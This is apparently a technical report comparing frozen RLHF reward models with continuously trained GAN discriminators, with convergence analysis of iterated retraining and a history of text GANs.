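# Frozen reward models versus co-trained discriminators in language model optimization

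## Two kinds of learned judge and three ways to schedule their training

A language model is a neural network that learns from large collections of text to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, something scores them, and an algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A short program can score answers to a math problem with a known solution. No such program exists for judging whether a summary or advice is good, so developers train a second neural network to produce the score. This report calls that network the *judge*. It calls the language model being trained the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions.

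In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses and the judge learns to predict their choices. The basic recipe trains the judge once and then freezes it. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, the judge learns to tell generated samples from real ones and keeps training as the generator improves. GAN training has a reputation for instability, partly because each network's problem changes as the other network learns.

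Language model training has been moving closer to GAN training. Several companies retrain their RLHF judges on fresh output, and *Right in the Right Way* (2026) lists recent methods that train a language model and its judge together. So it matters whether continuing to train an RLHF judge also brings the problems of GAN training.

### Training against a score

Take a prompt $x$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ writes several responses, and the judge gives each response $y$ a number $r(x,y)$. The training algorithm then moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

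$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The gradient term is the change in parameters that would make $y$ more likely. The advantage $A$ is the response's score minus a baseline, which is roughly the expected score for that prompt. The resulting update, called the *policy gradient*, makes responses that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely.

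The judge enters the formula only as a number, and no derivative passes through it. This is necessary for text. In an image GAN, the judge's gradient can be used to make a pixel slightly brighter, but Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *SeqGAN* that a word has no slightly altered version, so they trained their text generator by policy gradient. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) does the same and calls the judge's output a "reward". Text GANs and RLHF can therefore both be trained by policy gradient, and the differences between them must be in the judge.

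The algorithms differ mainly in how they get the baseline. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual choice in early RLHF, trains a separate network to estimate it and clips each update so that the policy cannot move far in one step. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the extra network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

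$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Four responses with scores 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.87, so their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Adding 100 to every score leaves the advantages unchanged. If all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *NGRPO* (2025) tries to fix this weakness. GRPO had become common enough that *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) called it the "workhorse" of training for reasoning.

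### How a judge learns from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to grade one on a scale. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into scores. In the form given by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the probability that a labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

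A gap of zero means a coin flip. A gap of 1 means the labeler picks the higher-scored response 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. The judge $r_\phi$ learns by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the winner of a labeled pair and $y_l$ the loser. Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, by a lot if the judge had the pair in the wrong order and by very little if it already had them far apart in the right one. Only differences count here too. Shifting all the scores for a prompt by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged.

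### The KL penalty and the optimum it fixes

A policy that maximizes the judge's score and nothing else will tend to find text that scores well for bad reasons (this is *overoptimization*). RLHF therefore usually charges the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

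The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy favors responses that the reference model would seldom produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the judge is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

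This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

with $Z(x)$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has a clean version of it. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective turns it into $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The policy has no influence on the first term, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The formula is much older than language models: *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics.

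If the reference model assigns two responses equal probability and the judge scores one of them a point higher, the optimal policy with $\beta = 1$ produces the higher-scored response 2.7 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is about 22,000.

With a frozen judge, the reference model, the scores and $\beta$ determine one optimal policy before training starts. That policy may be bad if the scores are bad, but it doesn't change during training. Retraining the judge moves the optimum, and a given change in scores moves it further when $\beta$ is smaller. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* notes that many GRPO implementations set $\beta$ to zero. With $\beta$ at zero, the optimum puts all its probability on the top-scoring responses, so a small change at the top of the judge's ranking can replace it entirely.

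### What the labels mean and when the judge learns

Discussions of frozen and moving judges often conflate when the judge is trained with what its training labels mean. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, for example, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate GPT-5 with a method called generative adversarial distillation (GAD). They contrast ordinary reinforcement learning, where the judge is trained once on a static dataset and then frozen, with their own judge, which "co-evolves" with the policy in an adversarial game. The two judges differ in both the timing of their training and the meaning of their labels.

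A *reward model* is a judge trained on *quality labels*, which rate a response or mark the better of two, regardless of who wrote them. A *discriminator* is a judge trained on *source labels*, which record only whether a response came from the policy or from a reference such as human writers, an expert or a stronger model.

Either kind of judge can follow any of three schedules. The developer can keep the judge *frozen* throughout policy training. With *periodic retraining*, the developer holds the judge fixed for a round of policy training, then refits it on new samples before the next round. With *continuous updating*, the judge changes at every step or every few steps of policy training.

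Basic RLHF trains a judge on quality labels and then freezes it. The standard description is OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. OpenAI trained a reward model on these pairs, then used PPO to train the policy against it with a KL penalty. These two training stages can be repeated with comparisons from the newest policy, though most of OpenAI's comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

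Repeating those stages gives *iterated RLHF*. In the version studied in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), each round starts with the latest policy writing two responses per prompt. The labeled pairs go into the training data, a new reward model trains on the data, and a new policy trains against that reward model. As a policy improves, its text becomes less like the judge's training data, which makes the judge's scores less trustworthy. Each round is meant to counter this by adding the policy's recent text to that data. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) followed this pattern and mixed new comparisons with old ones. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the rounds at Anthropic and Meta typically came about once a week.

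*DeepSeekMath* also describes an iterated variant. In each round, the judge continues training from its previous version on new samples plus 10% historical data, a simple form of *replay*, and the current policy becomes the new KL reference. If each round reached its optimum, the closed-form solution implies that the policy after two rounds would be $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp((r_1+r_2)/\beta)$, up to normalization. Resetting the reference would therefore keep the first judge's scores, including its mistakes, in the policy.

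Judges trained on quality labels were being continuously updated before RLHF was used for chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players while people compared clips of their behavior one or two seconds long. Policy training, labeling and judge training ran at the same time. Collecting all the comparisons at the start instead gave poor results. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long, repetitive volleys.

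A text GAN such as SeqGAN trains its discriminator on source labels, with real text as positive and generated text as negative, and updates it continuously. The SeqGAN paper describes the retraining as periodic, but it happens every handful of generator updates, so this report classes it as continuous. Chi and colleagues also tested a less familiar combination, in which they trained a discriminator on the output of a fixed policy, froze it, and only then trained the policy against it.

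| | Frozen judge | Periodic retraining | Continuous updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quality labels** | Basic RLHF (InstructGPT) | Iterated RLHF (Wolf and colleagues; the iterated variant in *DeepSeekMath*) | Robots and Atari (Christiano and colleagues) |
| **Source labels** | Comparison run by Chi and colleagues | No standard example | Text GANs (Yu and colleagues); GAD (Chi and colleagues) |

Some judges learn from both kinds of label. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) first trained a judge to recognize whether two responses came from the same language model, a task whose labels are close to source labels. They then tuned the judge on human rankings and used it to train policies. The judge finished learning before the policies began, so using source labels does not require training the judge and policy together, as in a GAN.

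### Who can win a comparison

GAD's discriminator uses the same Bradley–Terry loss as an RLHF reward model, but the responses being compared come from different sources. In RLHF, both responses usually come from the policy, so the labels rank the policy's responses against each other and don't rate the policy as a whole. In GAD, the teacher's response is always the preferred one ($y_w$) and the policy's is always the rejected one ($y_l$). Chi and colleagues sampled eight policy responses per prompt and paired each with the same teacher response. They treated the teacher's response as preferred in all eight pairs, and would have done so even if one of the policy's responses had been better.

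RLHF comparisons sometimes include outside text, and those cases show that how a pair is labeled matters more than which texts are paired. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) collected comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, some of which paired a model's summary with one written by the original poster. In the final evaluation, people preferred the summaries of the paper's 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time. Labels based on quality record those cases as wins for the policy, while labels based on source would have recorded them all as losses because the policy wrote the summaries. A discriminator rewards resemblance to the reference text, and a policy becomes easier to distinguish from that text as it surpasses it in quality.

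### Three senses of "moving target"

People often say that a judge which keeps learning gives the policy a moving target. The phrase covers three different things.

**(a) Changing reward.** Any judge that learns during policy training can score the same response differently from one week to the next, whatever its labels mean. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the difficulties specific to RLHF, because standard reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward function. Christiano and colleagues dealt with it by choosing policy gradient methods, which had already worked with changing rewards in adversarial imitation learning, a close relative of the GAN. The problem need not last, since the judge's scores can settle as more data come in.

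**(b) Policy-dependent ideal.** The ideal judge is the one that unlimited labels and capacity would produce. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the labelers correctly, the ideal reward model recovers their underlying scores, up to a constant for each prompt, whichever policy wrote the responses. The ideal discriminator's score for a response depends on how often the policy produces that response compared with the reference, so it changes with every policy update. With limited data and capacity, a real judge fits best where its samples lie, so the best *achievable* reward model also shifts with the policy, even though the labelers' standards do not. The Pong agents exploited this kind of gap between a reward model and the labelers' standards.

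**(c) Opposed training.** The judge's loss falls when the policy's output scores lower relative to the reference, while the policy is trained to score higher. GAD formulates this as a minimax objective. A reward model trained on pairs from the policy does not reduce its loss by lowering the score of everything the policy writes, because both scores in each pair fall together. Even in GAD, a uniform drop in the scores for one prompt does not affect the policy, because GRPO subtracts the group mean. The discriminator affects the policy only by scoring some of its responses to a prompt lower than others.

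A judge's correct scores can depend on the current policy even if the two are not trained against each other. For example, a judge could be trained to predict how often a response beats a fresh response from the current policy. Labelers would grade responses on quality, and the policy's responses would win about half the time. The correct score for any given response would still fall as the policy improved.

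Retraining a reward model brings back the changing reward by definition, but it is harder to say whether it also brings back a policy-dependent ideal and a judge trained in opposition to the policy. Once a policy has found a flaw in its judge, its newest output is full of the exploit. Labelers mark the exploit down, and the retrained judge gives lower scores to what the policy has just learned to write, much as a discriminator would. But labelers who like the new output will mark it up, which source labels never do. Wolf and colleagues leave three outcomes open at the start of their study. Iterated RLHF might cure overoptimization, merely postpone it, or replace each exploit with another in a recurring cycle. Which outcome to expect depends on whether retraining brings only the changing reward into RLHF or the other two features as well.

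## Why one changing judge settles and another goes in circles

A judge's scores can settle even if its training never stops. Whether they do depends on the judge that unlimited training would produce and on how strongly the judge and the policy respond to each other during training.

### What unlimited training would teach each judge

Suppose a discriminator compares two responses to the same prompt, $a$ and $b$, exactly one of which comes from the reference text. Let $\tau$ be the distribution of the reference text and $\pi$ the policy. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $a$ is the reference response is

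$$\frac{\tau(a)\,\pi(b)}{\tau(a)\,\pi(b)+\tau(b)\,\pi(a)} = \sigma\Big(\log\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}-\log\frac{\tau(b)}{\pi(b)}\Big).$$

The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the judge's prediction, $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$, equals this probability for every pair. So the best possible score is

$$r^*(x,y)=\log\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is a constant for each prompt. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove this for discriminators like the one in GAD and give a small example. There are two kinds of response, A and B. The reference produces them 80% and 20% of the time, and the policy 20% and 80%. The best discriminator then scores A above B by $\log 16$, or about 2.77. If the policy moves to an even split, the gap falls to 1.39. At 80/20 it is zero. If the policy overshoots to 90/10, A scores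 0.81 *below* B, although neither response has changed.

The ideal discriminator therefore gives every output the same score when the policy matches the reference, so the policy has no gradient to follow. GRPO weakens this stopping signal because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Small leftover differences, which may be only noise, then produce updates as large as those from earlier in training.

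Suppose the labels reflect quality, and let $P(a\succ b)$ be the probability that a labeler prefers response $a$ to response $b$. The loss on this pair is lowest when $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))=P(a\succ b)$, which doesn't depend on the policy. The policy only affects how often the pair appears in the training data, and so how much weight it gets. If one set of scores fits every pair, the weights don't change which scores are best. A reward model that has found those scores doesn't need to change when the policy does, as long as the earlier data covered the responses the policy now writes.

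If no set of scores fits every pair, which pairs the judge gets right depends on how much weight each pair has in the training data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the best Bradley–Terry reward model then depends on the policy that supplied the samples. For an extreme example, suppose 90% of labelers prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, and 90% prefer C to A. On data that is mostly A and B, the best judge scores A well above B, and the policy learns to write A. The new data is then mostly A with an occasional C, so the retrained judge scores C highest. The next round favors B, and the one after that favors A again. The policy goes in circles even though every label is an honest judgment of quality. Real preferences are probably seldom this circular. A more common reason for a poor fit is a reward model too simple to capture the labelers' standards.

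### A GAN small enough to solve by hand

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the GAN to two numbers. In their Dirac-GAN, the reference data is always 0, the policy always outputs $\theta$, and the judge gives an output $x$ the score $\psi x$. In its simplest, linear form, one training step of size $h$ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + h\psi, \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi - h\theta.$$

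The policy moves toward higher scores, while the judge lowers the score of the policy's output relative to that of the reference. Neither moves if $\theta=\psi=0$, which is the equilibrium. But if both update at once from anywhere else,

$$(\theta+h\psi)^2+(\psi-h\theta)^2=(1+h^2)(\theta^2+\psi^2),$$

so every step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+h^2}$. With $h=0.1$ that is only half a percent per step, but over 100 steps it comes to a factor of about 1.64.

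Suppose $\theta$ starts at 1 and $\psi$ at 0. The judge's slope turns negative and pulls the policy toward the reference, which the policy reaches after about 16 steps. The slope keeps getting steeper until the policy arrives, so the policy overshoots before the judge starts to reverse. A full circuit takes about 63 steps, and each circuit is wider than the last.

If the two models take turns, with the judge updating on the policy's new output, they stop spiraling outward but keep circling at about the same distance. Mescheder and colleagues show that extra judge steps per policy step don't stop the circling, because they act like a larger step size. Training the judge on comparisons, as GAD does, doesn't stop it either, because a pairwise loss gives this example exactly the same dynamics, according to *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025).

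Penalizing the judge's slope does work. Adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\psi^2$ to the judge's loss changes its step to $\psi\leftarrow\psi-h(\theta+\lambda\psi)$, so the slope decays unless the policy's error sustains it. With $\lambda=1$ and $h=0.1$, the distance from equilibrium shrinks to less than 1% of its starting value in 100 steps. For full-sized GANs, Mescheder and colleagues prove that such gradient penalties make training converge if it starts close enough to equilibrium and the generator can reproduce the data exactly. Adding noise to the data also makes the Dirac-GAN converge.

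It is unclear how much of this applies to text. The Dirac-GAN's policy and reference have no outputs in common until they coincide, and Mescheder and colleagues note that the instability arises only when the real data occupies a thin slice of the space of possible outputs. A language model gives every response some probability, so the ratio in the ideal discriminator's score is always defined. But two models writing a few hundred words each will almost never produce the same response, so a discriminator with limited data may still find a steep rule that separates their responses perfectly, as in the Dirac-GAN.

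### Retraining a reward model that is too simple

The next example, which is not from a paper, is a version of iterated RLHF in which each response is a single number $y$. The policy draws its responses from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean $x$, and $x$ starts at 1. The labelers' true reward is $-y^2$, so the policy's average true reward is $-x^2$, apart from a constant. The reward model can only be a straight line, and the line that best fits samples from a policy with mean $x$ has slope $-2x$.

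Each round restarts from the original policy and pays a KL cost, which is $(x-1)^2/2$ for moving the mean from 1 to $x$. Maximizing $-2x_t\,x-\beta(x-1)^2/2$ over $x$ gives the next round's mean:

$$x_{t+1}=1-\frac{2}{\beta}\,x_t.$$

If the true reward replaced the line, the best mean would be $\beta/(\beta+2)$. The recursion's fixed point is the same value, so a policy that reaches the optimum stays there. The table shows how the policy moves under this recursion and three variants.

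| Judge | $\beta$ | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, latest data | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.688 | 2/3 |
| Line, latest data | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Line, latest data | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 | −5 | 11 | 1/3 |
| Line, slopes of all rounds averaged | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Parabola | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
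| Ideal discriminator | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

With $\beta=4$, a frozen judge would leave the policy at 0.5, and retraining halves the policy's distance from the optimum each round. With $\beta=1$, the first round overshoots to −1. The judge predicts a gain of 4 from that move, but the true reward is unchanged. This is a small example of overoptimization, and retraining on the latest data makes it worse. Around −1 the true reward rises to the right, so the new judge's line slopes upward and sends the policy to 3. The policy keeps moving to responses that the current judge wasn't trained on and scores badly wrong, even though each judge is accurate about its own training data.

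Averaging the slopes of all rounds so far brings the policy to the optimum in round 3. Pooling the comparisons has the same effect here if both responses in each pair come from the same round and the line is a least-squares fit to the differences in reward. Averaging eventually converges for any positive $\beta$, but with $\beta=0.1$ the policy's mean swings past 100,000 before it comes back. So old data can't simply replace a KL penalty. Wolf and colleagues tested whether pooling helps real reward models.

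Which old data the judge keeps also matters. Suppose $\beta=1$ and three quarters of every training set comes from the first round. Each round now halves the error instead of doubling it, but the policy settles at −1/3 rather than 1/3, because the judge keeps fitting a region the policy has left. If instead each round uses the current policy as the KL reference, as in the iterated variant in *DeepSeekMath*, the recursion becomes $x_{t+1}=(1-2/\beta)x_t$. With $\beta=4$ the means are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, approaching 0, so the penalty slows the policy without holding it near the original model. With $\beta=1$ they alternate between 1 and −1.

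A better reward model removes the problem altogether. A parabola can represent the true reward exactly, so the first fit is right everywhere and the policy reaches the optimum in one round. Improving the discriminator would not help, because even the ideal one reacts to the policy. If the reference text has mean 0 and variance 1, the density-ratio formula gives the ideal discriminator a slope of exactly $-x$, and the recursion is $x_{t+1}=1-x_t/\beta$. This has the same form as the recursion for the line, but responds half as strongly to $x_t$. A reward model that is too simple and trains only on the latest data can therefore behave like a discriminator, although its labels are about quality. More capacity or wider data can fix the reward model, but a discriminator that fits its labels correctly will still react to the policy.

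Even the ideal discriminator settles if the policy moves less in each round. With $\beta=1$, its first optimum is at 0. If the policy goes only halfway there, it stops at 0.5, which is also the refitted discriminator's optimum. This is an argument for short rounds of policy training, but it holds only if the discriminator is fully refitted each time. In the Dirac-GAN, small policy steps failed because the discriminator also took only small steps and lagged behind.

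### The convergence condition for repeated retraining

The retraining example belongs to a wider class that Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, described. They study predictive models whose use changes the data they will next train on. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges more interest, for instance, and the higher interest makes default more likely. In iterated RLHF, a reward model with parameters $\phi$ shapes the policy, and the policy then produces a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ of responses for the next reward model:

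$$\phi_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\phi_t)}\big[\ell(z;\phi)\big].$$

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it gives rise to returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{L}{\mu}<1.$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data distribution can shift per unit of change in the parameters. The shift is measured by the earth mover's distance, the average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness constant $L$ limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change with the data or the parameters. The loss must also be strongly convex, meaning that it bends upward everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $\mu$. Under these conditions, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model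 by at most $\varepsilon L/\mu$.

In the straight-line example, a unit change in the judge's slope moves the policy's mean by $1/\beta$, and a unit change in the mean moves the refitted slope by 2. The product of these two effects is $2/\beta$, which is below 1 only when $\beta$ is above 2. The product is 1 in the row for $\beta=2$, which is why that row cycles forever, and 2 in the row for $\beta=1$, which is why that row diverges.

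Dropping any one of the assumptions can break convergence. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the loss is linear in a parameter that must lie between −1 and 1. The minimum is therefore always at one end of the range, and retraining jumps between 1 and −1 however weakly the data depends on the model. In another, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0, and no stable model exists.

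Including older data can widen the range of problems on which retraining converges. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, show that the guarantee of Perdomo and colleagues cannot be improved for retraining on the latest data alone. In a related setting with a different measure of sensitivity, they prove that averaging the last two datasets raises the limit on the reaction from 1 to about 1.155. The gain is larger in the straight-line example, where averaging the last two slopes lets the policy converge for any $\beta$ above 1, rather than only above 2. At $\beta=1$ it still repeats the pattern 1, 1, −1. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that when data responds only in part to the model, the factor is multiplied by $1-\alpha$, where a larger $\alpha$ means a weaker response. The run with three quarters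 of its data from the first round behaves this way.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the most general result. It proves that, if the loss is strongly convex, retraining on all past data leads to stability however the data responds to the model, even if a small change in the model makes the data jump. In the example with the cutoff at one half, the model trained on the full history settles near one half instead of alternating. But the general guarantee covers a model drawn at random from all those produced during retraining, not the last one, so a company that releases only its final policy would not get that guarantee.

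Stability means that the judge correctly scores the responses it leads to, even if those responses aren't good. In the straight-line example, the stable point happens to be the best policy, but another loop could settle on dull responses that the judge scores correctly.

### How far language models meet the assumptions

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues apply the convergence theorem to iterated RLHF and conclude that the sensitivity condition generally fails, because small changes in the reward model can lead PPO to a very different policy. This is too pessimistic for the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) shows that a language model's optimal policy can jump when the reward changes slightly, but that an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random, limits how fast it can change. The KL penalty gives the optimal policy the same exponential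 form, so for any positive $\beta$ its sensitivity also has a limit, proportional to $1/\beta$. Real training runs usually stop well short of the optimum, which also dampens the policy's response to changes in the reward.

Strong convexity is a bigger obstacle. The Bradley–Terry loss is a log loss, and Farina and Perdomo point out that log loss isn't strongly convex, even for linear models, unless the developer adds a regularizer. A neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters at all. Two reward models trained on the same data from different random seeds can end up with different scores, so the data don't determine the single refitted model that the theorem assumes.

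*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) changes the algorithm instead. It treats RLHF as a bilevel problem, in which one optimization contains another. The inner problem finds the best policy for a given reward model, and the outer problem finds the reward model that best predicts preferences between that policy's responses. Ordinary retraining treats the latest data as given, whereas PARL's outer gradient includes a term for how a change in the reward model would alter the policy and hence the data. Taken literally, this objective could favor a reward model simply because it steers the policy toward pairs that are easy to predict.

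Under the proof's assumptions, the average squared outer gradient over $T$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, so the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but not necessarily the best reward model. The assumptions include that the inner problem has a single best solution, that the matrix of second derivatives there has no eigenvalues near zero, and that exact gradients are available. Large neural networks violate the second-derivative condition, since many changes to their parameters leave the output the same. The algorithm also needs the inverse of that matrix, which would have billions of rows for a language model. In experiments with simulated robots and simulated labelers, the method needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods.

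*On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization* (Gaur, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) avoids the inverse and proves convergence to the best achievable reward model for neural networks. The proof assumes that the outer gradient vanishes only at a global optimum and that the network can represent the ideal reward model. It also assumes that every change in the policy's parameters measurably affects its behavior, which is false if any parameters are redundant. The number of samples grows as the permitted error to the power $-7/2$, so a tenfold smaller error requires about 3,000 times as many. The paper reports no experiments. According to the paper, earlier proofs either assumed that rewards are linear in known features or ignored the policy's effect on the judge's data, and one required $10^{18}$ times as many samples for the same tenfold improvement.

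The theory of reinforcement learning has similar gaps even when the reward is fixed. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), complete results on how much data an algorithm needs exist only for relatively basic settings. The book deals mainly with tabular problems, in which the policy stores separate probabilities for every situation it can meet. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need a table with about $10^{470}$ rows to cover every possible text of 100 tokens.

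## Text GANs of 2016 to 2020: a discriminator trained alongside the generator

Most language models first learn by *maximum likelihood*, which raises the probability of each next word in human text. During this training the model always continues human-written text, but in use it has to continue its own, including its mistakes. Researchers suspected that this mismatch, called *exposure bias*, made generated text worse. From 2016 on, many tried to remove it with GANs, whose generators train on their own output. Few of these generators outperformed ordinary maximum-likelihood models. A common explanation is that the discriminator kept changing during training, which is plausible given the circular dynamics of very small GANs, but the same systems also had several other weaknesses.

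### How SeqGAN trains

SeqGAN set the pattern for later text GANs. Its generator is an LSTM, a small recurrent network that writes one token at a time. Its discriminator is a convolutional network that outputs the probability that a finished sequence is real. Yu and colleagues train the two in this order:

1. The generator learns from real sequences by maximum likelihood until it stops improving.
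2. The generator writes fake sequences, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones.
3. The generator takes some policy gradient steps against the discriminator.
4. The generator writes as many new fakes as there are real sequences, and the discriminator trains on the mixture for one or more epochs (passes through the data).
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat.

A single score for a whole sequence gives no hint of which tokens helped. So after each token, the generator completes the sequence $N$ times, and the average score of these *rollouts* becomes the token's reward:

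$$Q(y_{1:t})=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D\big(y_{1:t},\,\text{completion}_n\big).$$

The last token needs no completion, so a 20-token sequence takes $19N+1$ calls to the discriminator.

For their main test, Yu and colleagues generated 10,000 training sequences with a second LSTM that had random weights, the *oracle*, so they could compute exactly how probable the generator's output was under it. The average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 9.04 for maximum likelihood and 8.74 for SeqGAN. They also trained a generator by policy gradient on BLEU, a fixed formula that counts word sequences shared with reference texts, and it reached 8.95. The co-trained discriminator therefore did better than a fixed score, although BLEU is a poor substitute for a frozen discriminator.

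Training stability depended on how often the discriminator was updated. When the generator took many steps per discriminator update, it improved quickly at first, but the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading. Extra discriminator epochs reduced the problem. Training was stable when the discriminator was updated after every generator epoch, and training it on several fresh sets of generated samples each time improved the results further. This evidence comes from a few learning curves on one artificial task, but it fits poorly with the idea that a changing discriminator causes instability, because the discriminator changed least often in the least stable run. That run looks more like overoptimization against an outdated discriminator than like cycling.

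A discriminator can also become too strong for the generator to learn well from it. When the generator had only 20 epochs of pretraining, the discriminator rejected almost all of its samples with high confidence. The rewards were then all about equally low, and the generator improved slowly and unsteadily.

### Sweeping the temperature

*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that the oracle test measures quality and ignores variety, so a generator that repeats one very probable sentence scores well. Any language model can trade variety for quality without further training by lowering its *temperature*, a number that divides the model's token scores before they become probabilities. Temperatures below 1 make likely words even more likely.

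On the oracle task, the published GANs that Caccia and colleagues list scored between 6.91 and 8.74. Caccia and colleagues' own maximum-likelihood model scored 9.40 at temperature 1 and 5.50 at temperature 0.4. At a temperature near zero, it reached 4.58 by writing the same sequence repeatedly.

For a fairer comparison, "Language GANs Falling Short" sampled each model at a range of temperatures and plotted its quality against its diversity as a curve. It compared maximum likelihood with SeqGAN, LeakGAN, RankGAN, MaliGAN and two adversarial methods that avoid reinforcement learning. It also tested a new GAN that combined improvements from several earlier papers and was tuned over 300 trials, compared with about 50 for maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood beat every GAN trained by reinforcement learning at every level of diversity, on both artificial data and news text. One of the two methods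 without reinforcement learning tied with it on the artificial data. On news, at temperature 0.8, maximum likelihood scored 0.32 on BLEU and 0.41 on Self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's sentences resemble one another. LeakGAN was worse on both, at 0.27 and 0.51.

The variety of the generator's output dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Caccia and colleagues' best GANs had the smallest learning rates and a lot of pretraining, so they had barely moved from the maximum-likelihood solution. Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, had found much the same with up to 100 trials per model. On the measure they used for tuning, the best results came from the lowest learning rate for adversarial training, and so from almost no adversarial training.

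### Training from scratch and from pretrained models

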